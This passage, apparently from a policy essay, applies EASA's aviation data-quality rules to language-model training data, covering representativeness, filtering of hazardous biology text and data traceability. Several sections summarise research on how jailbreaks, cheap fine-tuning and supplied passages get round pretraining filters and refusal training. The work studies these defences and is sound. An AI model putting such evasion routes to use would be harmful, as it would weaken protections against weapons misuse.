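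The results for the damage photographs were hard to interpret. EASA's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), lists only 28 training images, six validation images and three test images of lightning strikes. The team used principal component analysis to reduce the image data to a two-dimensional plot, then looked for gaps. The lightning images formed one tight cluster and one scattered one. The plot didn't show whether the images sampled a narrow range of strikes poorly or missed most of a wide range. Adding altered copies of the images made the plot denser but reduced the area covered, which the team interpreted as better completeness and worse representativeness. Another method, which records how strongly the network's neurons respond, showed no change in the overall pattern, so the team concluded that the model had learned nothing from the extra images. Three labels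 that an off-the-shelf tool flagged as wrong turned out to be correct on inspection.

Women made 25% of the 75,836 radio recordings but make up 4.9% of the world's pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians combined, so the data looked unrepresentative. When the team separated the speakers by role, women made 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to their share of about 5% of pilots, but 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, against a share of about 20%. Whether the data is representative therefore depends on which group the developer compares with which reference population. If the developer discarded recordings of women controllers to match their share of the workforce, the system would probably get worse at understanding women controllers. For accents, the team had 67 categories but no reference figures.

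The MLEAP project team found no general method for measuring completeness and representativeness, and concluded that experts must judge each case. Measuring completeness objectively requires knowing the full extent and distribution of the phenomena that the data describe, which are usually unknown. The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, including the type of data, the labelling and the intended level of performance. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, that no method they tried could isolate even some of these factors. Methods that worked for classifying images often failed on other tasks. For speech, the team tried four embeddings, which turn recordings into numbers so that software can compare them by meaning, but none captured meaning.

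EASA had already incorporated the interim lesson into Issue 02, which calls for several methods, chosen case by case, and in most cases extensive expert work. EASA also tells applicants to set requirements for a method before using it, so that they do not simply pick whichever method gives a favourable result. This seems a sound rule for any regulator of training data to adopt.

### Why the method breaks down for text

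Experts can at least argue about whether a runway camera has the right six or eight parameters. A language model's input is a string of tokens, and the number of possible strings is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens, or about 15 words, is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³, or about 10⁹⁴

A corpus of 36 trillion tokens, the size of Qwen3's, contains at most 3.6 × 10¹³ different 20-token passages. Nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish, but even if only eight tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, plausible prompts. The corpus could contain at most one in 32,000 of them. Real prompts are often much longer than 20 tokens.

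Any test of completeness for a language model has to group prompts into kinds, and the result depends on the grouping. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages by 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles. A corpus of 36 trillion tokens would have an average of 62 billion tokens for each of the 576 combinations. It would almost certainly pass a completeness check based on them, but the check would mean little because the health tutorials could contain billions of tokens and nothing about a dangerous interaction between two particular drugs.

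A taxonomy like this is still useful for describing a corpus. A regulator could ask for the share of each topic and format, and a sudden change from one model to the next might be worth asking about. But it would be a mistake to treat having data in every category as evidence that the model will behave well across them, for the same reason Stefani and colleagues give for aircraft encounters.

### Estimating what the data have missed

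A statistical method from the 1940s and 1950s, the Good–Turing estimate, avoids the need to list every kind of prompt in advance. It estimates the probability that the next item will be of a kind that has not appeared yet:

P(unseen) ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of items drawn and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why the formula works, one can check, for each item, whether the rest of the sample includes another of its kind. It doesn't if that kind appeared only once, so N₁ of the N items are of a kind that the rest of the sample lacks.

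If a developer sorts a million user requests into kinds and 30,000 kinds appear only once, about 3% of future requests should be of a kind missing from the sample. The developer could lower this figure by collecting more requests, and a regulator could set a maximum. No aviation regulator has proposed this for language models, but it would replace the vague demand for completeness with a number that an auditor could recompute.

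The estimate has serious limits. It again depends on what counts as a kind. If every differently worded request is its own kind, nearly all of them appear once and the estimate approaches 100%, while with 24 broad topics it falls to zero. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as past ones, which fails when users change their habits or attackers look for gaps. Developers can't apply it in the usual way to a finished pretraining corpus, because removing duplicates changes how many items appear once, so they would need the raw samples.

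Showing that the unseen probability is very small also takes a very large sample. With N classified requests, the smallest estimate above zero is 1/N, so showing a probability of one in a billion takes at least a billion classified requests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, an unseen probability of one in a million would still mean about 2,600 unfamiliar requests a day. Most would be harmless, but the estimate does not show which ones.

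### Using logs as the target distribution

Stefani and colleagues prefer operational data as the target, and developers of popular models have plenty of it. These developers could sort logged conversations by topic, language and task, and compare the proportions with those in a training or test set. They could also adapt EASA's discriminator by training a classifier to tell test prompts from logged ones. If the classifier did no better than guessing, the test set would resemble real use in every respect the classifier could detect.

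But different products have very different users. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans concerned computer programming. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 classed 36% of conversations in the Claude app, and 44% of business traffic through its programming interface, as computer and mathematical work. The comparison is rough because the categories differ, but no single distribution could represent all three. A developer that sells one model through several channels would have to say which channel a data set should resemble, or combine them with stated weights.

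What people use models for also changes. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, while practical guidance stayed near 29%. If all other messages form a fourth group, the KL divergence of the old mix from the new one is about 0.05. This is on the border between excellent and good on the scale that Stefani and colleagues propose, even though writing lost a third of its share, which suggests that the scale is far too loose for groups this broad.

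Logs are also biased because people stop asking for things that a model does badly, so a language or profession that the model serves poorly will be rare in them. A developer that collects data to match the logs will then have less reason to fix the weakness. This resembles the circular ODD, which aviation avoids by starting from the flights that people intend to make. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to supplement the logs with outside evidence, such as census figures on languages. A new model also has no logs before release, so its developer would have to use those of its predecessor.

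### Measuring performance by language

A regulator would probably do better to measure a model's performance in each language than to require each language's share of the corpus to match its share of users. A regulator could check those shares, since language is one of the few parameters of text that experts can list and software can detect fairly reliably. But models carry over much of what they learn in one language to others, so a model may do well in a language with 1% of the data and badly in another with the same share because that text is repetitive or poorly translated.

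*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages, so the scores are directly comparable. It found gaps of up to 24.3% between well-served and poorly served languages. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well have narrowed the gap, but the design would suit a regulator because it shows which users get a worse product without requiring access to the corpus. However, translated exam questions don't reflect what people in each country ask, and a good score on them would not show that the model recognises a local name for a poison.

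### Why developers change the proportions

A developer could, in principle, pretrain a model on data whose proportions match those of use. Developers don't try to, because they are looking for the mixture that produces the most capable model. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the distributions of text in sources such as web pages, code and mathematics, the model trains on

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … , where the weights w add up to 1

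The developer chooses how much weight to give each kind of data, often by training small models on several mixtures and predicting which will work best at full size. Meta's team did this for Llama 3 and settled on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. They also reduced the share of subjects that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. Wettig and colleagues found that changing the web's natural mix of topics and formats improved performance on later tests.

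Developers have good reasons to train on data that doesn't match how models are used. Code and mathematics seem to improve models' reasoning well beyond those subjects. Careful explanations are scarce, so developers may repeat them, while advertising copy is plentiful and models learn little from it. Developers also remove some material for safety. Matching the data to use would undo much of this work, and nobody has shown that it would make a model safer.

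Aviation has a milder version of the same conflict. EASA's MLEAP report describes a trade-off between representativeness and coverage, because developers must increase the share of rare cases for the model to learn them. A runway detector trained on haze only as often as haze occurs might never learn to handle it. EASA still expects applicants to consider representativeness in all three data sets, including the training set. An applicant can explain each departure from the target distribution for a narrow component, but pretraining developers depart from it throughout by design, and their explanation would be that the model scored better. Requiring pretraining data to be representative therefore looks misplaced, although requiring developers to record the mixture and their reasons for it would still be reasonable.

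### What the duty could mean for test data

Test data have a different job. They are supposed to predict how the model will perform in service, so matching the distribution of use is a sensible aim. The developer doesn't have to match it by collecting examples in the same proportions, though. It can test each category separately and then weight the results. If category k makes up a share πₖ of use and the model's error rate there is eₖ, the expected error in service is

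E = Σ πₖ eₖ

Suppose everyday questions make up 95% of a hypothetical medical assistant's use, and it gets 1% of them wrong. Questions about medicines make up 4.9%, with 4% wrong, and poisoning emergencies make up 0.1%, with 30% wrong. The overall error rate is low, at about 1.2% (0.95% + 0.196% + 0.03%), even though the assistant fails in nearly a third of emergencies. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten emergencies, too few to measure that failure rate with any confidence. A developer who tested 2,000 emergencies could measure it easily, and could still calculate the overall error rate by weighting each category by its share of use.

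A workable duty might therefore require a developer to declare the target distribution, its source and its date, test a minimum number of examples in every category, and publish each category's error rate beside the weighted total. If usage changes, the developer could recalculate the total with new weights and would need new tests only for new categories. Pairwise coverage would limit the number of categories. For example, 20 languages and 24 topics make 480 pairs. About 2,050 test examples per pair are enough to estimate an error rate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, using the formula behind the earlier figure of 18,500. The full set would need roughly 984,000. Software could grade that many answers, but people could check only a sample.

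This proposal is an inference from EASA's objectives, and it would work best for ordinary errors that users run into by accident. Usage logs would be a poor source of weights for deliberate misuse. An attack that appears in one conversation in ten million would add almost nothing to the total, however much harm it caused, and its share could jump as soon as someone published a successful prompt. For a hazard domain, a better approach would be to set a minimum number of tests for each combination of conditions and report the worst result.

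## Leaving hazardous material out of training data

EASA wants training data for every condition that a learned component may meet, because the component may fail wherever the data have a gap. Some language model developers create gaps on purpose by removing text on subjects such as biological weapons before pretraining, so that the model never learns it.

Developers more commonly let the model learn this material, then use post-training to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. But the knowledge stays in the weights, and users can sometimes reach it with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that a few hundred steps of further training can undo existing safeguards on such models, and that nobody can recall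 copies that have been downloaded.

### How a filter works

The developer first has to define the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, defined it by example, using a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons, such as making viruses more infectious. The papers are fairly harmless and stand in for more dangerous material. A language model picked out technical terms from part of the collection, and the team kept 6,178 that were specific enough to the subject.

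The filter then works in two stages. A text search keeps any document that contains fewer than two of the terms, and these made up about 92% of the pretraining corpus. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each document from 0 to 1, and the developer discards those above a chosen threshold. Because the text search takes little computing and handles most of the corpus, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

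### Choosing the threshold

In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the keyword search alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents and flagged 8.42% of the real pretraining corpus. Adding the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, cut the share removed to 0.94%. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and assumes for illustration that the second filter catches 80% of hazardous documents.

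| Filter | Documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Useful documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 84,200 | 20 | 83,220 |
| Keyword search, then classifier | 9,400 | 200 | 8,600 |

The keyword search catches 180 more hazardous documents but loses 74,620 more useful ones, or about 415 for each extra hazardous one. Only about 1% of what it removes is hazardous. The figure was 44% in the team's own test, where more than a third of the documents were hazardous, compared with one in a thousand here. A regulator who relied on the test figure would badly underestimate how much useful text the filter discards. At the same rates, about 8,200 hazardous documents would remain in the team's pretraining corpus of roughly 410 million.

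The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a document is hazardous, H the harm of keeping a hazardous document and B the benefit of keeping a useful one. Removing the document is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

If a classifier's scores are probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 treats keeping a hazardous document and losing a useful one as equally bad. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 for their main classifier, which would make keeping a hazardous document about 94 times as bad as losing a useful one. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a report from Anthropic, uses 0.939. That would make losing a useful document about 15 times as bad as keeping a hazardous one, which a company worried about weapons can't have intended. The two classifiers' scores are probably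 not true probabilities and not comparable. A rule that fixed a threshold would therefore mean little, and a regulator would do better to limit the share of hazardous documents that a filter misses.

### What the experiments found

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a mixture with more science and instructions. Both main filters used the keyword search throughout pretraining, and one also applied the classifier to the final mixture.

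| Filter | Documents removed (pretraining, final mixture) | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword search only | 8.42%, 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Classifier added for final mixture | 8.42%, 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score 25% on either hazard test. Filtering lowered the model's score to about that level on the test where it rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered model still scored well above chance, even though the team had already removed 405 items that three other models could answer without seeing the question. Subtler hints in the answers may account for some of the remaining score. Filtering hardly changed the model's general knowledge.

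The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the hazardous papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as those with the best post-training safeguards. The financial barrier is still low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be the attacker's main obstacle, since producing the collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000. But an attacker doesn't need the tests, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index. Their reply is more convincing for knowledge that is hard to find in print.

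Anthropic's filtering had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Filtering out this text lowered the model's score on a hazard test from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the distance to the 25% expected from guessing, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. The report describes the model only as medium-sized and doesn't give the share of data removed. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to remove.

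Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a page about hydroponic vegetables may contain one sentence about *E. coli*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to around chance and slightly reduced performance in biology, but did not harm other subjects.

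Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. To restore medical knowledge in the largest model, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after erasure, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering, although they used different subjects and compared it with different safeguards. The benefit of document filtering, the method developers are most likely to use, is therefore quite uncertain.

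Maiwald and colleagues tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 on average for viral proteins and hardly at all for others. Further training on the missing proteins, which cost $47 to $79, restored the model's performance on viral sequences.

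The average also hid large differences between viruses. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. An average result could therefore satisfy a regulator even though the model kept nearly all its ability on a virus capable of causing a pandemic. This is another reason to require results for each category.

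### What developers disclose about deployed models

OpenAI has made the clearest statement about filtering a deployed language model's training data. In the model card for the open-weight model it released in August 2025, it says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). It reused CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, so at least two deployed models had filtered data. For specialised biology models, Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

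Disclosures about newer frontier models are vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "filtered for quality and safety", without naming any hazard or giving the share removed. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions measures against illegal content but does not mention weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another recent language model, is more candid. The model's developers filtered out explicit content and personal data, but left detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

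The forms that OpenAI and Anthropic filled in have no question about filtering for weapons knowledge, so we can't conclude from them that the companies don't do it. Outsiders also can't tell how well any such filter works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that model cards often omit even the amount of data filtered, which makes comparison difficult.

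### Knowledge from prompts and tools

Filtering affects what a model learns in training, but a user can still paste a scientific paper into the prompt, and a model with a search tool can find the paper itself. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well on this test. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, made them much worse at using the passages. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

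The team replies that anyone who can supply the passage, or search for it, already has the information, so the model adds little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact but much weaker for a model working as an agent, which could find forty papers, reconcile their methods and explain the result to a beginner. Rathi and Radford offer a better reply for closed models. A model that lacks the knowledge has to do more of its reasoning in writing, which gives the developer's monitoring software more to examine. This would not help with an open-weight model, because the user can run it without the monitor.

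### Knowledge that a model can infer

A capable model might also work out what the developer removed. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in otherwise English documents. Current models can learn from far subtler evidence. *Open Technical Problems* lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

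In the experiments so far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger, but the filtered models may still have improved. In the protein experiments, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest sizes. The filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, though its training data contained no viral proteins. If a law set a fixed capability threshold, a filtered model could eventually cross it.

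Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may show "U-shaped" scaling, working better as models grow until they can learn from the few examples it misses. The largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and scored below 50% on a general knowledge test. Frontier models are much more capable, so the improvement with scale may not extend to them.

### Defenders need the knowledge too

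Vaccine designers and public health laboratories need much of the same biological knowledge as attackers. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed capabilities.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could instead offer two models, a filtered one for the public and a full one for approved users. The developer wouldn't have to pretrain twice, because it could train the filtered model further on the removed material. This works for closed models as long as the developer can identify legitimate users and keep the full version secure. Such a system tends to favour large institutions, so an independent scientist or a laboratory in a poor country might have trouble getting access.

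Another approach, called knowledge localisation, trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a designated part of the weights, which the developer can delete. This resembles the deactivation of unused functions that EASA requires. It may also tolerate labelling errors better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites experiments in which such methods still worked when only half of the harmful examples were labelled. However, the approach creates a complete model that someone could steal before the deletion.

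### What a duty to exclude would have to specify

None of these studies proposes a legal duty, so what follows is an inference from them. Such a duty would need a definition of each hazard, with examples of what it covers and what it doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using an existing test as their target. A regulator would have to decide whether, for example, a paper on how a vaccine strain loses its virulence belongs in the corpus. *Open Technical Problems* finds that safeguards seem to last longer when developers filter whole scientific fields than when they filter niche topics. A narrow definition may therefore give little protection, although it excludes less of the useful science.

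The duty should cover knowledge, not attitudes. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to provoke into toxic behaviour, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. A filter for hazardous content would also miss traits that models can pick up from harmless-looking data.

The regulator would then have to say which data the duty covers. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* is in English, while frontier corpora contain many languages, along with images and audio. Synthetic data need filtering as well. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, and a model that can generate hazardous material could put it back into a filtered corpus.

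The central number would be the permitted miss rate. To check it, an auditor could plant known hazardous documents in the raw data and count how many the filter removes. As with failure-free flight hours, a clean result means little unless the sample is large. For 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1% of such documents, it has to catch all of about 300 planted ones. Checking the finished corpus takes much more work. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one remaining document in 100,000 is hazardous, an auditor would have to review a random sample of 300,000 and find no hazardous documents, which would take about 5,000 hours at a minute each.

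The planted documents would have to resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange. In Anthropic's experiments, the classifier that did best on documents written by a language model did not help on the real corpus. Adding it as a second check left the model with slightly more knowledge of weapons than using no filter. The auditor should therefore also test the trained model on each category of hazard, with and without search tools, and limit how much its performance in ordinary science may drop.

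Even with these details, a duty to exclude hazardous material is easier to state than a duty to make the data complete, because nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model's data ought to contain. Specialists need only describe one hazard to judge exclusion, and finding a single such document in the corpus shows that the exclusion was incomplete. The regulator also doesn't need to define a target distribution, because the target amount of hazardous material is zero.

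The two duties can apply to the same hazard at different stages of training. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still tried to answer medical questions, and one wrote fluently that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A developer who leaves a subject out of pretraining therefore has to teach the model to decline questions about it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary ones, while the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So the developer would exclude the hazardous material from pretraining, but the refusal training and tests would have to cover the whole hazard domain, including harmless questions close to its edge.

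## Tracing data to its source and keeping test data separate

To check that a filter worked or that a corpus covers a domain, a regulator must first know what the corpus contains and how it got there. Aviation handles this through data traceability, an unambiguous, reproducible record that follows a finished data set back through each operation to its source. Data set independence depends on the same records, because ruling out overlap between two data sets requires knowing what is in both.

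### The trail that EASA expects

Under objective DA-04 of Issue 02, EASA has the developer write several DQRs about the history of the data. The developer must be able to determine where the data came from, trace them through every operation, and protect them from corruption while storing, processing or sending them. The matching means of compliance, DM-07-4, calls for an unambiguous link from each data set to the source data, including every intermediate version. The developer should also show that each operation is reproducible.

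For the runway camera, a training image might start as one frame of a video from a test flight. Engineers convert the file, shrink it to 512 by 512 pixels and adjust the colours, then someone marks the corners of the runway. A full record would identify the flight, the camera, the frame, the version of each program and the person who marked the corners. An inspector could pick any finished image, find the original frame, repeat the steps and get the same picture. If a bug in the shrinking program had moved every corner by a few pixels, the developer could find all the affected images without checking every image by eye.

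EASA considers traceability particularly important when developers clean or transform data. A common cleaning step is to fill a gap in a radar track with an average value. Without a record of that step, the filled-in point looks like a measured one.

These practices are not unusual in aviation. EASA based the list of DQRs on ED-76A, an existing standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. JARVIS (2026), a white paper from an EU-funded project that built digital assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports, also recommends traceability and version control for training data.

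### Choosing where the trail begins

Developers often get data from someone else, such as weather records from a meteorological office. In such cases, EASA lets them treat a later stage of the pipeline as the origin if they explain how the data were managed before that stage. The meteorological office can describe how it calibrates its instruments and rejects bad readings, and the developer can start tracing the data from the delivered file.

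EASA did not write this concession for web crawls, but a frontier developer would need it for much of its pretraining data. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public archive of web pages, and a developer could name a particular snapshot of that archive as the origin. Nobody can repeat last year's crawl, because pages change and disappear, but an engineer can download the stored snapshot and run the same operations on it again.

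Explaining what happened before the snapshot is much harder. Common Crawl can describe how its software chose and stored pages, but no one was in charge of the pages themselves. An address and a date show where and when the crawler found a text, but not who wrote it, where the author copied it from or whether a stranger edited it the day before.

The concession also does not limit how late in the data's history the origin can be. A developer who downloads FineWeb-Edu, a filtered selection from Common Crawl, could start the trail there and leave the filtering out. A developer could even declare the finished corpus to be its own origin, and the trail would count as complete without recording any steps. A rule for frontier models would have to close this gap, perhaps by requiring the trail to start at the earliest surviving copy.

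### Following a web page through the pipeline

Leading developers publish few details of how they process training data, but the makers of open models describe their methods fully. *OLMo* (2024), a paper on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists six steps for preparing the model's training data: filtering by language, by quality and by content, then removing duplicates, mixing sources and converting the text to tokens. Developers of closed models probably take similar steps and add others.

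The three filters are fairly easy to trace. For each document, the developer can store the web address, the date of the crawl, a hash (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does) and the score from each filter. To reproduce the filtering, the developer also has to keep the exact version of every classifier and its threshold. The records need to cover discarded documents too, because an inspector may want to know what a filter removed and why.

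Removing duplicates does more damage to the record of where data came from. The same article may appear at fifty web addresses, and the developer usually keeps one copy. If the record lists only that copy's address, the other 49 are lost. If the kept copy came from a site that copied the article, and the original publisher later asks developers not to use its work, a search for the publisher's address would miss the article even though it is still in the corpus.

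*MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for phones and similar devices, shows how much training data sources now overlap. Its developers combined several public corpora and found that three of them, including FineWeb-Edu, derived from Common Crawl. Wikipedia appeared in two sources, and scientific papers from the same archive appeared in two others. The developers removed exact duplicates by hash. To find near-duplicates, they converted each text into a list of numbers and counted two texts as a match if their lists had a similarity of 0.92 or more. Together these steps removed 11.6% of the tokens, most of them duplicated between the Common Crawl derivatives. An inspector can't reproduce the decision to keep or remove a document from that document alone, because the decision depends on everything else in the pool.

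Mixing adds another item to the record, because a list of documents doesn't show how often the model trained on each one.

Other kinds of data stop being traceable at different points. The table is inferred by comparing how developers produce each kind with what EASA requires.

| Data | What the developer can record | Where the trail weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed text | The supplier, the contract, the delivered files | The supplier may have bought or scraped the text itself |
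| User conversations | The product, the date, the consent setting | Anonymisation cuts the link to the user, and deletion removes the source |
| Synthetic text | The model that wrote it, the prompt, the settings | The trail continues into that model's own training data |
| Attempts during reinforcement learning | The task, the scoring rule, the version of the model | The model changes throughout training, so the developer must save many versions |

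Anonymisation need not breach the traceability requirement. EASA lists it as a manipulation that the DQRs may require, so a developer could record that it anonymised the data and accept the resulting break in traceability.

Synthetic text is harder to trace. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on the provenance of training data, warns that it can carry over bias and proprietary content from the training data of the model that generated it. A strict reading of DM-07-4 would require the developer of Qwen3 to trace a synthetic textbook to the earlier Qwen model that wrote it, then to that model's corpus, which may include text from a still earlier model. Rerunning the model may not reproduce the textbook, because small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic can change a token and everything after it. It would be more practical to store the generated text and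 the identity of the model, and to require a separate record of that model's training data.

### What open models show is feasible

The size of the corpus is less of an obstacle than it first appears. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a later model from the Allen Institute, has 3.2 billion training documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, according to Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*. If the developer stored 500 bytes about each document, enough for an address, a date, a hash and several filter scores, the records would take up

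3.2 × 10⁹ × 500 bytes = 1.6 terabytes

That fits on one ordinary disk. A corpus the size of Qwen3's might need eight times as much space. Intermediate versions of the text take far more, but companies that train frontier models can afford to store them.

The Allen Institute publishes its data, and anyone can look up the original web address of most pretraining documents. *Dolma* (2024) documents an earlier open corpus of three trillion tokens. Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if they opted out after the crawl. The developers could apply these later opt-outs only because they knew which site each document came from. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle images and audio, again with published weights,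 code, data and training recipe.

These projects don't fully meet EASA's standard either. Their records also start mostly with other people's crawls, and publishing a recipe doesn't prove that someone else could use it to produce an identical corpus. Their models are well behind the frontier in ability, but traceability is about the data, and these projects have kept usable records for trillions of tokens. A frontier developer who said that keeping such records was technically impossible would be hard to believe, although it could still have commercial and legal reasons not to publish them.

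Outside such projects, records are poor. *OLMo* notes that even developers who release their models often withhold the pretraining data, or document them in too little detail for anyone to reproduce the work. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) needed legal and AI experts to reconstruct the sources, licences and lineage of 1,858 fine-tuning data sets, even though these were small, popular and public collections that should have been easy to trace.

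A more recent audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), started from the best-documented data sets the auditors could find, the few public ones with complete licensing evidence. Even so, only 16 of the 58 links between these data sets and models trained on them preserved the attribution, or about 28%. The sample is small, and a missing licence notice doesn't prove that the developer has lost track of the data internally.

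A regulator could check a trail without rebuilding the corpus. An inspector could pick finished documents at random and follow each one back to the stored source, then pick raw documents and confirm that the filters keep or discard them as recorded. If about 300 documents in each direction were all correct, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the trails are broken. Aviation reviewers similarly trace software from requirements to code and back.

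### From an answer back to the data

DM-07-4 concerns the link from data sets to their sources. Tracing a model's answer to the training documents behind it is a separate problem, which researchers call data attribution, and even a perfect record of the corpus would not solve it. Attribution matters most after something has gone wrong, when an investigator wants to know which documents led the model to make a dangerous mistake.

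*Tracing the Data Trail* distinguishes systems that keep a record of an answer's source from methods that infer the source. A search assistant can keep this record because it retrieves documents before answering and can cite them. When the answer comes from the model's weights, someone has to infer the source afterwards.

OLMoTrace takes a model's answer and finds the longest passages that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive passages, one for every 20 tokens in the answer (about 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens), and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the prompt and answer.

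Searching 4.6 trillion tokens quickly depends on sorting them in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, like a dictionary with trillions of entries. Each comparison halves the remaining entries, so a search takes about

log₂(4.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 42 comparisons

If the exact text isn't in the list, the entries next to where it would be share the most opening words with it, so a single search also finds the longest match. Liu and colleagues ran the system on one server with 40 terabytes of fast storage, and it took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

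When the model stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, for example, OLMoTrace found pages with the same words. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. Thousands of pages may state the same fact, and the model may have learned it from one with different wording. GPT-4o rated the first document's relevance at 1.82 on average on a scale from 0 to 3, and the relevance of the first five at 1.50.

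Small changes in wording also defeat the method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Apertus's developers also trained their models to avoid repeating text word for word. This protects authors, but it probably leaves fewer matches for a tool like OLMoTrace to find.

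Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how a model's error on an output y would change if one training example z had counted slightly more:

influence of z on y ≈ −∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the error, ∇L is how the error changes as each weight changes, and H describes how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. A negative result means counting z more heavily in training would make the output more likely. H has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 32 billion weights would need about 10²¹ entries. An exact calculation would also need ∇L for every training document. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for corpora of trillions of tokens.

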